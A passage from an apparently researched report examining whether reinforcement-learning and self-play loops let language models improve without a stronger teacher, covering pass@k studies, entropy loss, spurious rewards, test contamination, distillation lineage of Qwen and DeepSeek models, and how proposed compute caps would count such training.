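The trained models also solved almost no problems that the base models could not. In one AIME 2024 comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

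By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. This is stronger support for the Qwen team's conclusion that a teacher expands the range of solutions a student can find, which is bad news for a capped developer with no stronger teacher.

Yue and colleagues contrast these results with games such as Go, where programs keep improving through self-play. They suggest that a language model has too many possible sentences to search at random, so it relies on pretraining to produce sensible attempts. Pretraining lets the model earn its first rewards but also keeps most of its attempts close to what it would have written anyway. They suggest that better exploration methods and tasks that give the model feedback over many steps could overcome this limit.

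### Could the base models just be guessing?

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely to happen at least once as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

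Lucky guesses become a serious objection at larger k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts and almost always in 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts per problem, a base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 and a trained one 83.3%. This is weak evidence that the base model could do more mathematics, since it may have just tried a wider range of numbers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which requiring correct reasoning as well as a correct answer changed such comparisons.

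### Longer training and harder tasks

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is that reinforcement learning needs more time. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia introduced prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). It limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy, which is replaced periodically, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the Nvidia team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 hours of processor time. The team reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

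Four of ProRL's eight authors later helped write *The Invisible Leash*. *The Invisible Leash* tested the ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Losses also outnumbered gains in the larger models tested, though by a much smaller margin. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23.

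ProRL's clearest successes were on puzzles. On a hard task of colouring the points of a network, training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%. The base model also reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts, so this was a very useful gain in reliability rather than a new ability. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

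Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle which it had not been trained on and which the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On programming contests, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

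The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a model with 27 billion parameters learned to write precise specifications of what a program should do, in a form that a computer could run and check. The researchers first fine-tuned the model for this task and then used reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of the test problems and the final model solved 96.3%. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned one had not, and failed only one that it had. It also did better with 8 attempts than the fine-tuned model did with 256. The gap between them narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the fine-tuned model might have solved more of the 33 with further attempts. But 256 attempts did not come close to closing the gap, whereas a few hundred were enough in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

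### How familiar strategies can solve new problems

Cheng and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to changes in how often a model uses each of its strategies. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most and drops the rest, and the remaining strategies keep their relative frequencies.

Suppose a base model uses strategy A on a new problem 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%. If training eliminates A, the model uses B 80% of the time and C 20%. It is then ten times as likely to solve a problem that requires C, but can no longer solve one that requires A. Pass@1024 depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1 in 1,024, so small changes to rare strategies can raise or lower it substantially. A rise in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

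For a developer under a compute cap, this distinction may not matter much, especially when a problem combines several skills. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that 10% to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. The base model already had every skill it needed, but it was unlikely to produce the full solution in the number of attempts the cap allows. Something like this may explain how easier theorems helped Self-Guided Self-Play prove theorems that plain reinforcement learning had not.

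Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new approaches by comparing 16 solutions from each version of the model on 240 questions. About 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search through sorted lists. Some of these approaches may not be new, because an approach that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from a sample of 16 attempts 72% of the time. The trained model also used fewer approaches per question, averaging 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24.

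### Why reinforcement learning reduces variety

A model can only learn from the attempts it makes, and most of those use approaches it was already likely to use. If two approaches both work but the model uses one of them 90% of the time, that one gets most of the rewards. Training then makes it even more common, and the other gradually disappears.

Researchers measure this loss with entropy. For a single token, it is:

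H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99, and 0 if the model is certain.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measure to protect entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7% of the improvement. They found that a simple equation linked the test score R to the average entropy per token:

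R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data, and the three algorithms tested gave the same curve. The score is b − a·exp(H), where H is entropy, so it cannot rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, a model scores 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 43% at 0.3 and 50% at zero. For Qwen2.5 models, fitting the equation to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one point.

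Better training methods can raise this ceiling, because entropy doesn't always have to fall. Cui and colleagues say that the equation may not hold for other kinds of training. Rewarding a right answer that the model rarely gives raises entropy, while rewarding a common one lowers it, so they held back the updates that were reducing entropy fastest. According to *Recipe*, a guide to the method in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, this raised average scores by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, the larger model gained 15 points.

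However, keeping entropy high does not guarantee a wide range of answers. In ProRL, the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model varied its wording more but gave the same answer more often. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some studies have improved models by lowering entropy, so entropy may not determine performance.

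Concentrating on one answer helps when that answer is right. It becomes a problem if the developer wants to continue the loop, because in later rounds the model can learn only from solutions it still produces.

### What the S-shaped curves predict

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how reinforcement learning improves with computation. They fitted the same S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later used for theorem proving, but in their version C is computation instead of attempts.

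They call the curve's ceiling, A, its asymptote. M is now the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B again sets the steepness. With B at 2, close to the value for their best method, a model achieves 50% of the possible gain at M, 80% at twice M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M, after which more computation would add almost nothing.

With the best method, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics approached a plateau of 0.61, measured as the share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours, so for stable methods a developer can estimate the plateau long before reaching it.

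An asymptote of 0.61 is a limit on average reliability, closer to pass@1 than to pass@1024. It does not mean that the model can't solve 39% of the problems, and it cannot show whether training added abilities or brought out existing ones. It also applies only to one combination of model, training data and method. In an early version of the method, calculating the final token probabilities with greater numerical precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger training batches also raised it. Many other changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the asymptote.

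A larger Llama 4 model had a much higher asymptote than a smaller one and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the view that pretraining strongly influences the highest score a model can reach, although the training method can also change that limit.

The S-shape is also partly an assumption. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a formula in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points indefinitely. Both fitted the first 200 steps of their runs almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula with no limit, while the one that also included programming flattened as the S-curve predicted. A developer whose scores are still rising steadily therefore can't tell from the fit alone whether a plateau is near.

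### Self-play that imitates example answers

Some methods called self-play have a different kind of ceiling, set by a collection of reference answers. In SPIN, a method from 2024, the model answers questions that have reference answers and is trained to prefer each reference answer to its own. The improved model then writes new answers, which are treated as the worse ones in the next round.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of imitation. One player in the game learns to tell the model's answers from the reference answers, and the other changes the model so that its answers are harder to tell apart. If each round of training works perfectly, the next model's probability for an answer is proportional to:

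p_modelˢ × p_referenceᵗ, where s = 1 − 1/β and t = 1/β

The two p's are the probabilities of that answer under the current model and in the reference data, and β controls how much the model changes in each round. With β at 2, each round removes at least half of the remaining difference between the model and the reference data, by a standard measure, so at most an eighth is left after three rounds. Once the two match, their answers can't be told apart, so the model stops changing.

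Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an improved version of the method on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The model's average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense rose from 63.2 to 65.6 in the first round, 66.3 in the second and 66.7 in the third. In a run of six rounds, the score levelled off after the third. A developer could restart progress with better reference answers, but under a compute cap these would have to come from people, an older model or a process that had already improved on the model's own work.

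## Did the published successes really do without a stronger teacher?

Nearly all the self-training experiments described so far began with a finished model that the researchers had downloaded. A stronger teacher could have helped train that model even if none took part in the self-training. The model developers' reports show that one did in most of the best-known cases.

| Experiment | Starting model | Problems | Verifier | Other aid from larger models |
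|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, distilled from a 671-billion-parameter model | Human mathematics in Lean, plus its own theorems | Lean | GPT-5 mini removed faulty theorems; GPT-4.1 mini wrote examples for the guide |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, pretrained partly on a 72-billion-parameter model's text; also Llama-3.1-8B | Its own | Python interpreter | None known |
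| R-Zero | Qwen3 base models, pretrained partly on text from Qwen2.5 models | Its own | Majority vote | GPT-4o, only to measure accuracy |
| SPICE | Qwen3 base models; also OctoThinker | Its own, based on web documents | Answers in the documents | None known |
| Self-Verified Distillation | Qwen3-4B and 8B, probably the versions distilled from larger Qwen3 models | Existing questions without answers | The model itself | None known |
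| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained on web pages that included OpenAI models' answers | Existing problems | Known answers and test programs | None known |
| AlphaZero | A network with random parameters | Games against itself | Rules of the game | None |

### What the starting models inherited

Many researchers start from Alibaba's Qwen models, which are free to download and good at mathematics. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used two Qwen2 models with 72 billion parameters each to write pretraining text on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and a reward model of the same size to help select the best of it. The smaller Qwen2.5 models therefore learned partly from much larger ones. Qwen2 models trained on about 7 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb the 72-billion-parameter version took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times MIRI's ceiling.

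Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this kind of process self-improvement in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. The label suits their largest model, because an earlier model of the same size generated part of its training text. The new model scored 66.8% on competition mathematics, 5.3 points more than the earlier one, but it also started from a better general model and trained on more human-written material. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned from the same generated text, so the earlier model was a stronger teacher for them.

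The programming models had this help too. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba added the whole mathematics collection to their pretraining data. Absolute Zero's loop needed no human-written problems, but its Qwen models had already been trained on mathematics written by a 72-billion-parameter model. This may help explain why training on programming tasks improved their mathematics so much more than Llama-3.1-8B's.

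Earlier Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Alibaba then distilled the smaller post-trained versions from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, which each took about 5 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. R-Zero and SPICE avoided this distillation by starting from base models. Lee and Liang probably didn't avoid it, since their models already solved around 60% of AIME 2026 before the experiment.

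Self-Guided Self-Play had the most direct help. Its 7-billion-parameter starting model had learned from the same 671-billion-parameter model that it later beat. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained the pair:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, split hard theorems into smaller steps, and a 7-billion-parameter prover proved each step.
2. DeepSeek combined these proofs with V3's written reasoning into a few hundred examples. It fine-tuned the large prover on them and on other proofs that Lean had checked.
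3. The large prover improved through reinforcement learning, with Lean as the verifier.
4. DeepSeek fine-tuned a small model on what the large one had written during that stage, then gave the small model the same reinforcement learning.

Bailey and colleagues also used two OpenAI models in their experiment. GPT-5 mini cut their 5,000 theorems to 3,323 by removing those that a translation error had made impossible to prove. This reduced wasted practice and raised the share that the solver could prove, but it gave the solver no proofs. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 sample ratings to teach the guide the right output format, which raised the share of properly formatted ratings from 54.7% to over 99%. These samples may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement, but they explain little of the result, because the version without a guide did almost as well.

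DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero, is a cleaner case. DeepSeek pretrained it on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But the company acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI models, and that its model may have learned from them. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points out that the training depended on a base model that already guessed well. Text from other companies' models may be part of the reason it could.

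DeepSeek tried to rule out this kind of help with its run on Qwen2-Math-7B, the small mathematics model that did improve through reinforcement learning. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, so it could not have learned from the output of reasoning models like o1. But it still had a stronger teacher, because a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had written part of its mathematics training text too.

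Models from another family may also have been trained on other models' output. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports using about 1.7 million mathematics samples with answers by one Qwen2.5 model, and keeping only those that a larger Qwen2.5 model rated at least 9 out of 10. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data, most of it rephrased web text. Rephrasing does not always require a stronger model, though, since the 8-billion-parameter model in Kang and colleagues' experiments rewrote web pages as usefully as a much larger one.

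### Gains from random rewards

A starting model can also contain abilities that almost any further training brings out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 steps with useless or misleading rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
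|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they rarely helped other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo models improved substantially only with correct ones.

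Part of the explanation is a habit that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a Python program without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, while the rest were right only 28.0% of the time. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. If nothing else had changed, an increase to 90% would have raised the score by 8 points to about 58%, and even an increase to 100% would have added less than 12 points. So the habit accounts for perhaps half of the 21-point gain at most.

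Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm limits each change in a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before the algorithm stops raising it, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information.

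The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, exaggerate their gains by testing the original model under poor conditions. Qwen's base models do much worse when a prompt includes the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to handle those markers.

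### Memorised test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that the test problems were already in Qwen's pretraining data (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
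|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete MATH-500 problems, often without having seen the question itself. It could hardly have done this without memorising many of the problems.

The researchers then trained the same model on random arithmetic expressions newly generated by a program. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from problems the model had memorised. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and the model may have had no helpful habit in arithmetic for random rewards to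 strengthen.

Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems suggest that contamination explains much of the effect but perhaps not all. Random or wrong rewards added about 10 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data, rewards other than correctness changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* favours an explanation based on entropy and argues that the problems it used for reinforcement learning were not in Qwen's training data, but Qwen could still have memorised the test problems.

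*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside Qwen models and traced the gains to layers that retrieve memorised answers. But it assumed that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into the pretraining data, so its choice of questions already assumed part of its conclusion.

A gain on one Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the loop's judgements. Majority voting added 27 points in the experiment above, which would look like a great success if nobody had tried random rewards. Shao and colleagues also repeated two published methods on ten models, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others.

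Contamination also affects the pass@k comparisons, many of which used Qwen2.5 models and older tests. A base model given many attempts may produce a memorised answer at least once, which makes it look more capable than it is.

Some closed-loop results hold up better. Lee and Liang tested their models on AIME 2026, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba trained Qwen3. Qi and colleagues used logic puzzles and several model families. In their tests, a Qwen2.5 model gained far less from its own judgements than from true answers. SPICE improved the OctoThinker models more than it did the Qwen models.

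### How much of the gain belongs to the loop?

Defenders of these experiments can reply that a larger model's earlier help only sets the starting point. Each experiment measures the gain from that point, and in most of them no larger model helped produce that gain.

The reply is strongest where a model ended up well beyond any model that could have taught it. DeepSeek released V3 three months after o1 appeared, so most of the OpenAI text in V3's training data probably came from older models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 and R1-Zero scored 77.9%, so imitating GPT-4o's answers cannot explain R1-Zero's result. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver also surpassed its former teacher, though the solver had far more attempts at each theorem.

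Lee and Liang's result is more ambiguous. Even after training, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.3% of AIME 2026 problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which may have been one of its teachers, had scored 81.5% on the previous year's test, so the model was probably still weaker than its teacher. The loop may only have helped it make more reliable use of what it had already learned from that teacher.

Whether a loop works at all may also depend on earlier help. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning on small models failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which had been trained on mathematics text generated by a larger model, did improve. The models differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the text was the cause, but a developer under a compute cap could not assume that a model without such help would improve as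 much.

How much this matters depends on the cap. Training the Qwen and DeepSeek teachers took less than 1% of Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP cap each, so his scheme would allow them. Under MIRI's treaty, the published results would apply fairly directly to the old models still in circulation, and less directly to a new model trained from scratch on human text.

### The cleanest evidence

AlphaZero had no stronger teacher at any stage, yet it became stronger than any program or person that could have taught it. This proves that a loop can keep improving without a stronger teacher where the rules provide a perfect check, but it doesn't settle whether a language model can. Bailey and colleagues mention a similar project, in which Poesia and colleagues (2024) had a system build up mathematics from its axioms alone.

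For language models, the cleanest evidence comes from 2022, before chatbots had filled the web with their answers. That year, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, an earlier training loop that *DeepSeek-R1* cites. The model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. The researchers started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. On a test of common sense, the trained model did about as well as a model 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone. Self-training with an outside check therefore worked before stronger teachers were common, though on much easier questions than today's.

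A direct test would train two models of the same size, one on human text alone and the other on a mix of human text and a larger model's text, and then run the same loop on both. If both gained equally, the larger model's help would matter only for the starting score. None of the experiments in the first table included this comparison.

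## How would the cap itself limit the loop?

Even a loop that needed no help from larger models would have to fit within the cap. Unlike ordinary pretraining, the loop uses compute to generate and check answers, and the model may write many answers for each one it trains on. The cap leaves less room for the loop if the rules count this work. A cap also limits the size of the model, which may affect how long the loop keeps producing gains.

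### What the rules count

Aguirre's recursive rule, set out in Keep the Future Human, is the broadest. Under this rule, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference to the model. Rejected answers therefore count, and so do the checks that rejected them, because a different result at either point could have changed the training data. Failed trials are an exception, so if a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the discarded models do not count.

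Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts the operations in a training run, which it defines as any process that optimises a model's parameters by learning or search. The definition includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". In both, the model generates answers during training, so the operations used to generate them presumably count. The draft does not specify whether those operations also count when the model generates the data earlier, in a separate job.

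The European Commission's guidelines are the most explicit about synthetic data. A provider checking whether its model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP must include the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not public. In the Commission's example, a model writes 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Besides the exclusions for teachers, reward models and public data, the provider can leave out compute used for evaluations and for failed experiments in generating data. Rejected answers therefore count unless the developer abandons the whole loop. The provider's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

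The Commission counts an earlier model's training toward a successor's compute if the successor starts from the earlier model's parameters. If the successor starts from scratch and only learns from the earlier model's output, the exclusion for teachers covers the earlier model's training.

| Computation | Aguirre | MIRI's draft | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, on the natural reading | Counts |
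| Writing training data beforehand | Counts | Unclear | Counts unless the data is public |
| Training an earlier model that wrote the data | Counts | Does not count | Does not count if the new model starts from scratch |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if a person discards the resulting model | Each training run has its own limit | Do not count |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a rule close to Aguirre's. They would count everything a developer spends developing the final system, including teachers and discarded work. They would exempt open models and data that the developer got for free, except perhaps those it had released itself within the previous six months or so. By their account, the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, but the final version leaves out the teachers' training.

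Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for money, because text written by models is cheap but takes a lot of computation, which developers can avoid by buying expensive text written by people. A cap on computation alone would therefore push developers towards human data, and the push would be stronger if more of the loop's computation counted towards the cap.

Some of that work is hard to count under any rule. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers had other models write entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

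### A worked example

Suppose a developer under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP pretrains a model with 30 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. This takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and leaves 2.8 × 10²³ for a loop. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the model has P parameters and writes n answers of similar length for each one it keeps, then:

computation per kept token ≈ (6 + 2n) × P

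With eight answers for each one kept, this comes to 6.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the developer can afford about 420 billion kept tokens. If the rules did not count generation, the same computation would pay for training on about 1.6 trillion. The difference grows as problems get harder and the model needs more attempts to find a good answer:

| Answers written for each one kept | Kept tokens, generation counted | Kept tokens, generation not counted |
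|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 8 | 420 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 100 | 45 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 1,000 | 4.7 billion | 1.6 trillion |

Even the token count in the last row is more than the roughly 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen2.5-32B. A rule that counts generation toward the cap would therefore limit how hard the practice problems can be long before it prevented practice altogether.

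MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower ceiling for post-training, which it defines as any training run after pretraining. The loop could therefore use only 10²³ FLOP, and the 420 billion tokens would fall to about 150 billion. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that this ceiling is meant for models older than the treaty, so a final text might treat new models differently.

The example also leaves out the computation needed to check answers. Running a short program or checking a proof usually takes much less computation than writing the answer with a large model. But a model that judges its own work has to read every answer, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which would reduce the 420 billion kept tokens to about 250 billion. More careful checking takes far more computation. Lee and Liang's models used up to 168 calls to write and check eight solutions. If each call were as long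 as a solution and one solution in eight was kept, the developer would end up with only about 27 billion kept tokens. Under a cap, an outside check would save computation as well as prevent mistakes.

Rewriting web pages for pretraining takes comparatively little compute, because the developer can keep most of the output. Reading a page and writing a new version of similar length takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. If the model or one of the same size rewrote 30% of the training text this way, the developer could train on 4.6 trillion tokens instead of 5.6 trillion. Some developers have used more compute on synthetic data. Epoch AI puts the compute for phi-4's synthetic data at about 25% of the Microsoft model's pretraining compute, though it calls this a relatively extreme case.

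Under a cap, the developer cannot use the loop's compute for pretraining. The loop can still be a good use of that compute. Epoch AI thinks performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had instead used o1's extra compute to continue pretraining GPT-4o.

### Chains of models

Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a model that learns from an older one must count the older model's compute toward its own total. Suppose a developer trains each model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on text that the previous model wrote. The first model's total is 2 × 10²⁶, the second's is 4 × 10²⁶, and the fifth's is 10²⁷, so a sixth would be illegal. A chain of 20 models could average at most 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, before counting the computation used to write the text.

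A significant human change to the text stops the count, but the scheme does not define "significant". Rewriting a model's textbook would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether choosing the best of ten versions would. Regulators would need a precise definition, because it could determine whether a succession of models ends at the fifth or continues.

Aguirre's separate limit on running speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would constrain a loop less, because a model with 30 billion parameters could still generate more than a billion tokens per second.

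The other two sets of rules do not add up the steps in a chain this way, so they limit the size of each step but not the number of steps.

### How much computation have real loops used?

In the long theorem-proving run, Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models generated just over 6 billion tokens. Writing these took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training on all of them would have taken another 2.5 × 10²⁰, for a total of roughly 3 × 10²⁰. The total is probably an overestimate, because the solver trained only on correct proofs of the harder theorems. Even this figure is about 1/300 of MIRI's post-training ceiling.

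That loop took little compute partly because its proof attempts averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens. R1-Zero wrote far longer answers, and its reinforcement learning used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. At their nominal speed of 989 trillion operations per second each, those chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. Real training never reaches the nominal speed, and at 50% of it, the share that the European Commission assumes in its examples, the run would have taken 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

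Counting tokens gives a much lower estimate. The model made about 5.3 million attempts during training, and DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters per token. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, generating and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The two estimates would agree if the chips had averaged about 4% of their nominal speed. This is possible because chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

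Epoch AI gives a far higher figure, which is almost certainly too high. It puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, which would be about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice what the chips could have done at full speed. The chips run about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, but even then they would have had to average over 90% of full speed to reach that figure.

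| Estimate of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | FLOP | Compared with MIRI's post-training ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| From tokens, assuming 10,000 per attempt | 1.6 × 10²² | About a sixth |
| From chip hours at 25% of nominal speed | 9 × 10²² | Just below |
| From chip hours at 50% of nominal speed | 1.8 × 10²³ | Almost twice |
| Epoch AI | 6.6 × 10²³ | More than six times |

The comparison is fair because DeepSeek-V3 predates any treaty. MIRI's ceiling lies within the range of plausible estimates, so it is unclear whether the treaty would have allowed the best-known success of checked practice. Inspectors who could measure the chips' actual work could answer this better than outsiders relying on published figures.

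European law is more lenient toward this kind of training. The European Commission says that a company modifying another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. By every estimate in the table, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than that.

Even by Epoch AI's figure, the run would have used less than 0.1% of Aguirre's cap. But a developer who kept increasing compute at the 2025 rate, tenfold every three to five months, would go from 10²³ FLOP to the full cap in 12 to 20 months.

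### Does a loop need a growing model?

Besides running out of computation, a loop could stop because the cap fixes the model's size or running time. Liu and colleagues, who measured learnable structure in self-play data, argue that a loop cannot keep going with a model of fixed capacity. As the solver improves, useful training data has to contain more complex patterns, and eventually the model has no room to represent them. If a task requires longer reasoning than a fixed running time allows, the model is cut off and fails, and more training does not help. They therefore want both the model's size and its running time to grow from round to round.

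The mathematics behind this claim supports only a weaker one, that the shortest description of the data, counting both the program and the remaining errors, never gets longer as the model grows. This is because a larger model can represent everything that a smaller one can. It does not mean that the learnable part gets larger.

In one of their experiments, the amount of learnable structure rose with the solver's size and then fell, perhaps because the largest solvers memorised the data. A larger proposer did not guarantee better data either, since a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote data with more learnable structure than an older Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion. Neither of their experiments enlarged a model during a loop, so the claim that sustained progress requires growth is still a hypothesis.

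If it is right, a cap would be a serious obstacle, because a larger model takes more computation at every step. In the worked example, a round that keeps 10 billion tokens takes 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP with a 30-billion-parameter model, so the cap allows 42 rounds. If the model doubled in size after every round, the cap would allow only five, the last with 480 billion parameters.

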